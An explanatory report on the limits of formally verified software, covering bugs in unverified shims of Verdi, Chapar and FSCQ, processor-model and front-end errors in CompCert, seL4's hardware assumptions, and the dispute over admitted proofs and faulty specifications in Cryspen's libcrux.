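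Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the 16 bugs they found in verified systems with the 555 from unverified ones. The unverified systems have many more features, large development teams and a great many users who report problems, while the verified systems were research prototypes. The researchers also looked for new bugs in the verified systems but collected known bugs from the unverified ones.

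Chance could also explain the contrast between zero and 12 protocol bugs. Only about 2% of the 555 bugs were in protocols, so 16 bugs picked at random from the sample would include no protocol bug about 70% of the time. However, most of the sample comes from components that the verified prototypes barely had, such as management tools. Communication, recovery, logging and protocol code account for only 58 of the bugs, and the 12 protocol bugs are about a fifth of those. At that rate, a random set of 11 bugs would include no protocol bug only about 8% of the time. This rough calculation favours verification, but not conclusively.

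The search itself is better evidence, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and checked for mistakes that other researchers had found in unverified systems. A proof also gives a clear reason to expect no protocol bugs. Still, the team studied only three systems and says that nobody can know how many bugs it missed.

The sample also includes 17 communication bugs, 8 recovery bugs and 21 bugs in logging or snapshots, so teams that verify nothing make mistakes in the same places where the verified systems had shim bugs. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT CSAIL lecture notes on the research, similarly suggests that unverified systems probably have shim bugs too. The bugs in Verdi and Chapar were in ordinary code, which verification left as error-prone as it would have been anyway.

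### Is a false assumption a specification bug?

Verdi's developers confirmed all six shim bugs that Fonseca and colleagues reported. Chapar's developers also confirmed the bugs reported in their system, but added that it does guarantee causal consistency if the communication properties stated in their formal model hold. They suggested remedies such as replacing UDP, adding acknowledgements so that servers can detect lost messages, limiting input size, and including reordering in the model.

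Their defence is correct about the theorem, but it does little to help someone running the server, because Chapar's own shim used UDP. A user would have had to compare the formal model with the networking code to discover that the guarantee did not apply.

Whether Chapar's false assumption counts as a specification bug depends partly on how "specification" is defined. Fonseca and colleagues say that a specification includes assumptions about the environment, and they call the verified code's expectations of the shim a "low-level specification". By that definition it could count, but they classify all 11 of these bugs as shim bugs. Goldweber and colleagues did count QBFT's faulty attacker model as a specification bug.

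Their choice makes sense because developers could make only one of the assumptions true by writing code. Chapar's developers could write a shim that delivers each update exactly once and leave the formal text as it is. QBFT's developers had to correct the model, because no code can stop a real attacker from copying a signature.

Whether the assumption or the shim was at fault also depends on what Chapar's developers intended. If they meant to prove a result about reliable networks, the assumption was right and the shim was wrong. If they meant the theorem to cover the server they released, the assumption was too strong. A network model that allowed duplicates would have exposed the problem, because the theorem would have been false and the proof would have failed.

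The stack overflow is harder to classify, because there was no formal statement about memory that could have been wrong. Verdi's developers set out to prove only safety, and a server that crashes doesn't violate safety because it gives no wrong answers. Many of the other crashes in Verdi and Chapar also defeat the purpose of the system without contradicting any property that the developers tried to prove.

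The study's count of two specification bugs out of 16 depends on these choices. It would be much higher if every false assumption about the network or the disk counted as a specification bug.

### Testing only the edges

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a test kit called PK ("Panacea Kit"). It concentrates on the interfaces between verified and unverified code and does not test the verified code itself. These interfaces usually amount to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base.

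To test the shim, the kit replaces Verdi's verified code with three small programs. One checks that messages between servers arrive unchanged, another does the same for messages between clients and servers, and the third checks that the log is intact after recovery. While these run, the fuzzer interferes with the network and disk. The kit also uses time limits to detect when a server has crashed or stopped responding.

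To check specifications, the kit disables parts of the program at random and reruns the proof, much as Ji's later tool FAST does. When the researchers tried this on three functions in IronFleet, the kit rediscovered the missing protection against duplicate requests after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. The search can take this long because IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels, and a change passes verification only if the tool happens to make matching changes in both. A developer also has to choose which functions to test.

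For the verification tools, the kit supplies checks that ought to fail and reports a problem if they pass.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the faulty check in Chapar's client program and one of the tool bugs. Simple tests could therefore have caught most of these mistakes. But the researchers had already found the bugs and used them as a guide when building the kit, so we can't infer from this result what share of unknown bugs it would catch in another system.

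The shim tests have much less code to cover than ordinary tests, because once developers have written down what the verified code expects, they can test the shim without running the rest of the system. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend sharing shims between projects. Each of the three systems had its own, so none benefited from fixes that others had already made.

Another option is to verify more of the shim. The MIT CSAIL notes suggest placing the verification boundary at a narrow interface where the assumptions are simple. IronFleet's record supports this advice, although we can't tell from one system how much of its success came from where the boundary was placed.

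### Lost data in a verified file system

FSCQ, a file system from MIT, had the same kind of fault. According to MIT CSAIL's *Project overview*, it was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification covering crashes. In the original 2015 version, every operation either took full effect or appeared not to have happened, even if the machine crashed halfway through.

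*Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) tested FSCQ with two tools, Ace and CrashMonkey. Ace generates short sequences of file operations. CrashMonkey runs each sequence and records everything the file system writes to disk. CrashMonkey then reconstructs the disk as it would look if the power had failed just after the program asked for its data to be saved, lets the file system recover, and compares the saved files with what should be there.

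The tools need no access to the file system's source code, so they test the verified and unverified parts together. Mohan and colleagues ran about 3.4 million sequences on Linux file systems over two days and found ten new bugs in two of them, btrfs and F2FS. They gave FSCQ only the simplest set, 300 sequences with one main operation each. That was enough to find a bug:

1. Write 4 KB to a new file.
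2. Save everything to disk.
3. Write another 4 KB at the end of the file.
4. Call fdatasync, which asks the file system to save that file's data.
5. Crash.

After recovery, the file was 4 KB long instead of 8 KB. The second half was missing even though the program had made an explicit call to the file system to save it.

Mohan and colleagues traced the fault to an optimization in the code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to C. Coq generates the Haskell from the verified source, but the connecting code is unverified, like the shims that had bugs in Verdi and Chapar. FSCQ's developers acknowledged the fault and released a patch in October 2018. The patch's title, "Disable logged writes for crash safety", suggests that they switched off a feature rather than extending the proof to cover it.

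Mohan and colleagues ran the same 300 sequences on a second verified file system, Yxv6, and reported no bugs in it. A test this small is weak evidence that Yxv6 has none.

FSCQ's specification may also have contributed. *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification* (Chen, Chajed et al., 2017) describes a faster version of FSCQ that delays some writes. Its specification treats file contents separately from metadata, such as file names and sizes. After a crash, the file system may return to any of several recent versions of the metadata. A call to fsync leaves only the newest version, whereas fdatasync makes file contents permanent in all of them.

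In the test that exposed the bug, the second write made the file longer, so it changed the metadata as well as the contents. Taken literally, the description by Chen and colleagues seems to allow a crash to restore the older, shorter file even after fdatasync. The MIT CSAIL lecture notes say that FSCQ's specification for fdatasync did not match what some users expected, though they do not connect this with the bug that CrashMonkey found. The connecting code is still the best-supported explanation, because Mohan and colleagues located the fault there. But if the specification did permit the shorter file, extending the proof to the connecting code would not by itself have ruled out the loss.

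## Assumptions about languages and machines in verified compilers and kernels

The shims in Verdi, Chapar and FSCQ were ordinary code, which developers could test, repair or even verify. A proof about a program also relies on formal descriptions of the programming language and the processor, and these are harder to check. The C standard defines its language in English, and a processor is a physical object, so no proof can show that a formal description matches either one. The compiler CompCert and the kernel seL4 both date from before 2010, so they are good cases for studying how such descriptions hold up over time.

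### What CompCert proves

CompCert translates C programs into assembly code, a readable form of a processor's instructions. Its theorem applies to programs that it compiles successfully and that have no undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for actions that may have any result, such as reading past the end of an array. For these programs, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C program. It makes the same calls to the outside world in the same order, and it finishes only if the C program would.

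To state this theorem, CompCert's developers had to define mathematically what C programs and assembly programs do. They wrote one formal description of C, called CompCert C, and another for each family of processors, including PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V. All these descriptions belong to the trusted computing base. If the description of C is wrong, CompCert may preserve a meaning that the programmer never intended.

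The compiler also has unverified code at both ends. The front end, which is partly unverified, turns the text of a C program into the data structure that the theorem describes. The verified part then produces a list of instructions, including pseudo-instructions that each stand for one or more real ones. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), trusted OCaml code expands the pseudo-instructions that allocate stack memory and copy blocks of memory. More OCaml code prints the instructions as text, which an assembler and a linker from another supplier turn into an executable program.

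### Finding compiler bugs with random programs

Testing a compiler with random programs is difficult because the tester has to know what each program should print. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem with differential testing, in which they compiled the same program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. With three or more compilers, the one that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault.

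Testing compilers against each other works only if each test program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several results, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. If a program depends on either, two correct compilers can produce different results.

Yang and colleagues therefore wrote Csmith, a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs without these behaviours. Csmith wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow, forces array positions into range, and tracks what each pointer may refer to. If a new fragment of code fails the safety checks, Csmith discards it and tries again. Each finished program prints a checksum, a number that summarises the final values of its global variables. If a compiler bug corrupts one of these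 values, the checksum will usually change. Large programs worked best, especially those of about 81 kilobytes.

Comparing compilers' outputs can't reveal a mistake they all share. Such mistakes seem rare, since Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Five were commercial and five were open source, including GCC (79 bugs) and LLVM (202 bugs). The eleventh was CompCert. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 as if 1 were larger.

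### The bugs in CompCert

Six of the bugs in CompCert silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the unverified front end. One affected a function that returns −1 <= (1 && x), where x is an unsigned integer. In C, (1 && x) is either 0 or 1. Since −1 is less than both, the function should always return 1, but CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0.

C has intricate rules about when to treat numbers as signed, and under them this comparison should have been signed. Treating it as unsigned converts −1 to the largest possible number, which gives the wrong answer. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler to cover such conversions.

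Two other bugs came from a mismatch between the processor model and the real instructions. They involved the stack frame, the part of the stack that holds a function's local variables. On PowerPC, CompCert allocated a frame with a single instruction that contained the frame's size as a negative number. In one case this number was −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for it and can't hold a number below −32,768. In CompCert's model, the corresponding pseudo-instruction creates a block of memory of the requested size, so the proof holds however large the frame is.

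CompCert's developers knew that their model left out this limit. In CompCert's *Library Asm*, the PowerPC model from version 1.6, they explain that they don't try to capture the 16-bit restrictions because the assembler will report an error if a number is too large, and because their code generator avoids exceeding the range. With large stack frames, however, the generator did produce numbers outside the range. The assembler rejected the faulty code, as they had expected, so the user got an error message instead of a wrong program.

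Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes in CompCert. They found no bugs in its middle end, the part of a compiler that optimizes the code between reading the C program and writing the assembly code, though all the other compilers had bugs there. They tested a development version of CompCert for about six CPU-years, and in early 2011 it was the only compiler in the study for which they could not find any incorrectly compiled programs using Csmith.

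This is strong evidence for the proof, because Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to find middle-end bugs, but weaker evidence for CompCert's description of C. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursive functions, function pointers or dynamic memory, so a mistake in describing any of these could have gone unnoticed.

Regehr, a member of the team, later tested CompCert 2.0 and 2.1, which had a new register allocator and support for 64-bit integers. Version 2.1 could also replace function calls with the function's code, an optimization CompCert's developers had expected to be very hard to verify. Two million random programs exposed no bugs in CompCert and one in GCC. Xavier Leroy, who leads CompCert's development, replied that Csmith had been a great help in finding cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. CompCert's theorem does not rule out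 such errors because it applies only when compilation succeeds. Leroy added that Csmith is also useful for validating the formal description of C.

### A processor model that was wrong for nine years

Differential testing can find an error in a processor model only if the error leads to wrong code. In February 2019, CompCert's developers corrected two model errors that had not led to wrong code.

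One error was in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions compute a memory address by adding the contents of two registers, the small storage slots that hold the values a processor is working on. If the first is register 0, the processor uses the number 0 instead of the register's contents, but CompCert's model used the contents. For example, if register 0 contains 1,000 and register 5 contains 20, an instruction given those registers in that order reads from address 1,020 in the model but from address 20 on the processor.

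The other error, in the x86 model, concerned a flag that the processor sets after comparing two floating-point numbers. CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) explains that in both cases the compiled code was correct but "was proved correct against the wrong specification". The code could be correct despite the PowerPC error if CompCert never put register 0 first in such an instruction.

The PowerPC error was already present in version 1.6, released in January 2010, so it lasted at least nine years. It was visible in the text of the 1.6 model, which contains a short function for the register 0 rule, with a comment explaining it. The definitions of instructions that add a constant to a register use this function, but the definitions of instructions that add two registers, a few lines away, do not. A reader who noticed the difference would have had good reason to check the PowerPC manual.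 *Module Asm*, from the more recent CompCert, applies the rule to both kinds of instruction but still leaves out the 16-bit limits.

### Errors that a new optimization could expose

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, by David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé, examines everything that CompCert's users have to trust. It describes several more mistakes in processor models that probably never caused wrong code but could have after a change to the compiler.

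Some of these involved pseudo-instructions. A pseudo-instruction often overwrites a few registers to hold intermediate results. The processor model must list these registers so that the compiler doesn't use them for values it needs later. Developers have to keep the lists consistent by hand with the unverified code that expands the pseudo-instructions, which is in a separate file. The lists for ARM, its 64-bit version AArch64, and RISC-V all had omissions. These seem to have been harmless, because CompCert did not use the missing registers for values it had to keep.

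For some pseudo-instructions, the missing register was the one that holds the return address, where the processor continues after a function finishes. Functions normally save this address to memory and restore it at the end, but some compilers skip the save and restore in functions that don't call any others. CompCert does so only on PowerPC, and only partially. If a developer had added the same optimization for AArch64 or RISC-V, some functions could have returned to the wrong place even though every proof still passed. A wrong model is therefore dangerous in the same way as a weak specification, because the proof may not catch bugs introduced by later changes to the code.

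A research version of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor had a different kind of error in its model of the processor. The KVX has an instruction that reads from memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid, instead of stopping the program. The model also returned 0 for invalid addresses, but it treated more addresses as invalid, such as one just past the end of an allocated block. The processor checks only whether the address is in a page of memory that the program may use, so it may return whatever is stored there. An optimization that relied on getting 0 would have had a valid proof but produced wrong code. The developers corrected the model by making the result undefined, so proofs can no longer rely on any particular value.

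CompCert's model also assumes that a program's requests for memory never fail, so in theory a verified optimization could remove a programmer's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization in CompCert that does this.

### Wrong code from the trusted parts

Other mistakes did produce wrong code. CompCert has a built-in operation for copying a block of memory, and the code that expands it has to choose registers that don't conflict. On four processor families, a faulty check sometimes accepted registers that did. CompCert, the assembler and the linker all finished without an error, but the resulting program was wrong. The bug was fixed in version 3.10 in November 2021, according to the changelog (CompCert, 2025).

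The printing code had bugs too. In the Kalray version, it printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. The compiler rarely used this instruction, and the developers found the bug only when they tested with random programs.

Monniaux and Boulmé also mention two bugs in CompCert's front end. In one, a program declared an array t of three characters and then, inside a function, another array t of four characters and an array s of the same size as t. CompCert gave s three characters, but the C standard requires four because the inner t is declared before s on the same line.

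None of the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé report were in the verified parts of CompCert, and most were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. They recommend ordinary remedies, such as systematic tests for every instruction and every choice of registers. They also think researchers give too much attention to the theoretical risks of proof assistants, which caused none of these bugs.

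Yang and colleagues reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, compared with eight bugs and a handful of crashes in CompCert, which is a smaller compiler. These counts do not by themselves show that CompCert's releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, as has been claimed. The absence of middle-end bugs in CompCert is more informative than these totals, because it matches what the proof covers.

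An earlier bug is harder to attribute to the unverified parts. CompCert's theorem originally covered only programs compiled as a single unit, but most large C programs consist of many files that are compiled separately and joined by a linker. Version 2.4 could miscompile such programs. In one example, the first file sets x to 1, writes 0 through a pointer, and then prints x + x. A second file defines the pointer so that it points to x, so the program should print 0, but it printed 2. When CompCert compiled the first file, its analysis of read-only data did not account for what the second file might contain.

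The proof of the analysis assumed that the whole program was in one file. Researchers found the bug while extending the proof to separately compiled files, and CompCert's developers adopted the stronger theorem in version 2.7 (June 2016). Like the stack overflow in Verdi, the bug was in verified code that ran outside the conditions of its proof. Here, though, removing the assumption was enough to expose the bug, because the proof then failed.

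The same work exposed a false assumption about CompCert's support library. On some processors, CompCert converts a floating-point number to a 64-bit integer by calling a helper function. If a program defined its own function with the same name, CompCert used that one instead. In one example, the programmer's function always returned 3, so converting 5.0 gave 3.

### What seL4 assumes about its hardware

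A kernel controls the hardware directly, so a proof about it depends on many details of the machine. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct, and seL4's developers now divide this assumption into several that are more precise.

The proof leaves out caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The developers assume that the kernel's assembly code manages both correctly and that neither affects the kernel's behaviour. If the kernel took away a program's access to some memory but left an old translation in the TLB, the program might still be able to use that memory, although it could not in the model.

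The proof also assumes that devices using direct memory access (DMA) are absent or behave properly. DMA lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious driver could tell the device to overwrite the kernel. The kernel in memory would then differ from the one that was proved correct, even though the kernel's own code had no bug. To keep the guarantee, anyone who uses these devices has to verify their drivers, which can be a lot of extra work. Drivers for other devices can't break the kernel's security.

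The proof is somewhat less rigorous than usual in its treatment of virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs from each other and from the kernel. The kernel sets up this mechanism, but the mechanism also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify this assumption by proving a set of conditions. The proof checker can't verify that the set includes every necessary condition, and the developers say that users have to trust them on this point.

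seL4 also has a proof of confidentiality, which shows that secrets do not leak between programs. It assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, and the developers know that this is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in 2018, work in this way. They are a serious problem for real processors, but they don't contradict seL4's theorem, because its conclusion covers only the channels in the model.

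The boundary of the seL4 proof is easier to check than CompCert's. In *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, a participant explains that the developers list all the ways into the kernel by hand. The prover then rejects the whole proof unless every function the kernel can reach from there has a proof or an explicit assumption. A developer therefore can't forget to mention an unverified function, though the assumption about it may still be wrong. seL4's developers also warn that proofs of some properties apply only to certain processors and configurations, so users have to check that the version they run is covered.

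In a statement that Monniaux and Boulmé quote, Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, argues against compiling the kernel with CompCert and combining the two projects' proofs. The projects use different logics, and nobody can be sure that they make the same assumptions about what C code means. If those assumptions differ, each theorem can be true and the combination can still fail. Heiser thinks it is safer to compile seL4 with GCC and check the compiled result against the proved source.

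### Assumptions that developers wrote down

Developers had stated some of these assumptions before anyone reported a problem, while others were mistakes that they did not know they had made.

| Assumption | Stated in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPC numbers fit in 16 bits | yes | Csmith found violations, and the assembler rejected the code |
| CompCert compiles the whole program at once | yes, in the theorem | wrong code in version 2.4 |
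| PowerPC adds the contents of both registers, even register 0 | no, a mistake in the model | wrong model, correct code |
| Pseudo-instructions change only the listed registers | yes, but the lists were incomplete | wrong model, apparently correct code |
| DMA devices do not overwrite seL4 | yes | users must verify the drivers |
| seL4's model includes every way to leak information | yes | false for timing |

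When developers write down an assumption, users know what to test or avoid. Csmith generated programs whose large stack frames violated a limit that CompCert's developers had described in their source code. A tester who read the note could have targeted that limit directly. seL4's developers likewise tell users which drivers need special care.

But a list of assumptions can be complete and still hide many errors. seL4's developers list as a single assumption that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. A similar assumption for CompCert would cover the register 0 error, the incomplete register lists and the faulty instruction on the Kalray processor, but it wouldn't help anyone find them. Someone would still have to compare the model with the processor one instruction at a time.

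CompCert's changelog records the mistakes its developers found and fixed, while seL4's list of assumptions shows where faults could still be, mainly in the cache and TLB handling, assembly code and start-up code, which the developers review by hand. The list doesn't show how often they have found faults there, so we can't use it to compare the reliability of the two projects. seL4's developers say these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof checker, and CompCert's record supports this.

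### How far long use helps

CompCert as a whole has become more reliable through years of use, partly because its developers have extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. Version 2.3 added a verified parser in 2014. Version 3.10, released in 2021, added verified handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one unit of memory. The unverified code that handled bit fields in earlier releases had needed repeated fixes.

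Users with strict safety requirements can also avoid the parts that remain unproved. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the developers of the platform's core software strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had qualified for use with a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time the use of a compiler counted towards the certification of critical aircraft software.

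The benefit to the processor models is less clear. Ordinary use can't reveal an error that has no effect on the compiled code, which is probably why the register 0 mistake lasted so long. Experience with one processor also didn't prevent similar mistakes on others. After the PowerPC stack frame bugs, CompCert's developers fixed numbers that were too large for their instructions on AArch64, on x86 in 2021 and on ARM in 2024. Monniaux and Boulmé warn that the assembler may not catch every such mistake.

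Between 2019 and 2022, CompCert's developers corrected the models of all the processor families it supports. Some of these models were fairly new, since RISC-V support dates from 2017 and AArch64 support from 2019. The release notes from November 2022 to February 2026, when CompCert 3.17 came out, describe no further errors in a processor model. The models may well have improved, but the developers added no new processor family during that time, and the register 0 rule went uncorrected for much longer.

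Monniaux and Boulmé think the most useful next step would be to validate CompCert's processor models against real machines. For ARM, other researchers have written a detailed formal description and tested it with ARM's validation suite. CompCert can't use that description directly because its model is more abstract. For example, it represents a pointer as a block of memory plus a position inside it, whereas a real processor stores a single number. Someone would have to connect the two descriptions, and even then, it would be unclear whether code compiled by CompCert works correctly with libraries built with other compilers.

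## Gaps in proof coverage, axioms and verification tools

A proof checker has verified every step of the CompCert and seL4 proofs, though the proofs rest on assumptions about languages and machines. Some projects described as verified lack such a complete check. Their developers may have left files unproved, stated lemmas as axioms, or used a tool that reports success when a proof has failed. The build can finish normally in all three cases, so a user who sees only the result can't tell how much the checker examined.

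### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Its documentation page, Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3*, is headed "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" and warns that the library is a pre-release. libcrux includes ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both follow US standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) explained in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* how they proved that their ML-KEM code never stops with an error and computes the right results.

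In the latest version of *Verification Theatre*, from June 2026, Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Eleven were new discoveries. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code, and four were in formal specifications or proofs.

Some of the nine had already caused trouble. One, a byte-order mistake, made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. In another, unverified replacement code made libcrux produce wrong secrets and invalid signatures on ARM processors that lack a particular instruction, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025). A third was a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse nonces, numbers that it must never use twice with the same key. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in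 Cryspen's Verified Code* explains that this could let an attacker forge or read messages, depending on the cipher.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a consultancy that sells security audits and benefits when people doubt developers' own assurances. Cryspen's business depended on customers trusting verified code, and Bhargavan, its chief research scientist, had written the specification file that contained two of the bugs. In June 2026, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs, under Franziskus Kiefer. Bhargavan now leads Cryspen, which concentrates on verification tools, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

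### A signature check that could never fail

An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers called z. Large numbers in z could reveal information about the secret key, so the signer discards any attempt that contains one and tries again. The standard also requires whoever verifies the signature to reject it unless every number in z is smaller in absolute value than γ₁ − β, where γ₁ and β are constants.

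libcrux compared the numbers with 2γ₁ − β instead, as Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, γ₁ is 131,072 and β is 78. The correct limit is therefore 130,994, but the limit in the code was 262,066. The signature format can't represent a number larger than 131,072, so the check could never reject anything, much like the one in Chapar's client program. The signing code in the same library used the correct limit.

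Only a dishonest signer could produce a signature in the gap between the two limits. Libcrux would accept that signature while other libraries rejected it, so two systems might disagree about whether a certificate or a software update was valid. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms the fault. A developer introduced it in January 2025 while reorganising the code, and the developers fixed it in March 2026.

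No proof covered this check. libcrux's build file for ML-DSA listed 27 modules to verify, including arithmetic and basic encoding. It marked all the others as "admitted", which means that the verification tool F* accepts them without proving their obligations. These included the main routines for signing and verifying. Even with a correct specification for the signature check, the build would not have compared the code with it.

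### A multiplication that ignored one of its inputs

The four faults inside the verification boundary were all mistakes in formal text.

| Formal text | What it stated | What it should have stated |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA multiplication | x times x | x times y |
| ML-KEM decompression | add 1,664 before dividing | add half of the divisor before dividing |
| ML-KEM encryption | add polynomials that are in different representations | convert one of them first |
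| ML-KEM decoding lemma | 12-bit numbers fit in 1 bit | 12-bit numbers fit in 12 bits |

The multiplication belongs to the version of ML-DSA for processors with AVX2, a set of instructions that work on several numbers at once. F* can't check what a processor instruction does, so Cryspen's developers described each one in a specification file. One function in the file was supposed to multiply two 16-bit numbers, x and y, but it multiplied x by itself.

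The file also contained about five statements on this function, for example that multiplying x by a power of two is the same as shifting the bits of x to the left. These statements are true of ordinary multiplication, but if x is 3 and y is 2, the shift gives 6 and the function as defined gives 9. An attempt to prove the statements from the definition would have failed, but the developers had written them as axioms, so F* required no proof. They had also hidden the definition from the solver, so the solver never encountered the contradiction.

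Contradictory axioms can prove anything, so Symbolic Software concludes that F* would accept incorrect code because of this file. That is true in principle, but it may overstate the practical danger. The axioms alone describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does. To prove something false, a proof would also have had to use the hidden definition, and Symbolic Software gives no example of one that did. The program that users run was unaffected, because it uses the processor's own multiplication.

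### Proofs that the build skipped

The decompression mistake survived for a different reason. ML-KEM compresses numbers to save space. To restore an approximate value, it multiplies the compressed number by 3,329, divides by a power of two, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, half of 3,329, which is correct for compression because compression divides by 3,329. When the divisor was 2, the specification decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

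libcrux's running code used the right constant. Symbolic Software writes that complete proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. In fact, the proof would have failed, since the correct code and the faulty formula give different answers. The failure would have led the developers to the mistake. But the build admitted the module that connected the two, so F* never attempted the proof. The missing conversion in the encryption specification escaped notice in the same way.

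The false lemma about 12-bit numbers was in a module that Cryspen listed as fully verified. Such numbers range from 0 to 4,095, so they don't all fit in one bit. A developer had added the lemma in a change intended to replace an admitted proof with a real one. The build skipped modules marked as slow unless someone turned on a special option, and no automated job in the repository did so. Even when F* processed the module, it ran in a "lax" mode, in which the routine responsible for this lemma accepted every goal. Cryspen's status table had "yes" in the correctness column, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

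### What Cryspen conceded and disputed

Bhargavan published his reply on 12 February 2026, before Symbolic Software had reported any of the four faults in specifications and proofs. He accepted that libcrux had bugs and took personal responsibility for the one on ARM, which he had missed because the machines he tested on never ran the replacement code. He acknowledged a bug in an unverified wrapper around code from HACL*. He stressed that Cryspen had not verified all of libcrux and that it documents what it has proved for each part. It had started revising that documentation to describe these limits more precisely. He maintained that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

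Symbolic Software objected that he had mentioned only two of the six problems then public and left out the reused nonces in hpke-rs. It cited the three ML-KEM faults in response to his claim about verified code.

The four faults refute that claim only if "code" includes specifications and lemmas, which users also have to trust, as well as the program that runs. None of the faults made libcrux compute a wrong result. Bhargavan also wrote that developers must reverify all the code before they merge a change, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped slow modules by default.

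The two companies also quarrelled over the reports. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked it on GitHub, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, then adopted the same fixes four days later. Cryspen's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues. The March fixes to ML-DSA also credit the discoverer.

### How Amazon describes its proofs

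Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but its developers managed them differently. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarises the paper, reports that Amazon states that it has verified only portions of its libraries. Amazon also reruns its proofs after every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has proved on each platform.

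*Verification Theatre* does not rank the two projects by number of bugs, and Amazon's proofs also have limits. At Amazon, too, the word "verified" covers several different guarantees. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Amazon's account of an earlier set of proofs, says that they cover only inputs of fixed sizes. The developers chose the sizes to exercise every branch and boundary case, but a proof for one message length doesn't apply to others, so users depend on the argument that the chosen sizes are representative.

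Kostic (2026) describes two tools used to verify Amazon's newer ML-KEM code. One checks the C code for memory and type errors, and in some cases for correct results. The other proves that the handwritten assembly computes the right results. To know whether a particular function is correct, a user therefore has to find out which tool checked it and for which properties.

Outsiders can do much of this checking. Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and standard command-line tools. The auditor finds the modules that the build excludes or admits, compares the formal specification with the published standard, especially the constants, confirms that the solver receives the proof obligations, and compares the results with the developers' public claims. The first step would have shown that libcrux's main signing and verification routines were unproved, and the second could have revealed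 the wrong decompression constant.

### When the proved program differs from the one that runs

Even if the build runs every proof, the proofs may describe a different program from the one that runs. Cryspen verifies its newer Rust code with a tool called hax, which translates the code into F* in 35 steps. If a step changes the code's meaning, the F* proofs may not hold for the original Rust code.

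*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of gap in this process. The translation may change the meaning of the code, F* may treat an operation as an axiom with no definition of what it computes, and developers may add assumptions they haven't proved. Kobeissi demonstrates these gaps with five small cryptographic programs he wrote for the purpose, not with bugs he found in libcrux.

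One of them concerns arithmetic overflow. hax assumes that a program stops if a number becomes too large for its type, as Rust programs do in debug builds. In the faster release builds that users receive, the number silently wraps around instead. The proof therefore establishes that the program either gives the right answer or stops, but the released program can also continue with a wrong answer. This happens only if other code calls the function with inputs that violate its precondition.

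Another program uses a command that has no effect in Rust but creates an axiom in F*. The code sets a bit of a secret key that it should clear, and the next line assumes that the bit is clear. F* can prove any later postcondition from this contradiction. The signatures still work, so tests also pass when they sign a message and verify the result. An honest developer is unlikely to write exactly this, but might assume something false by mistake.

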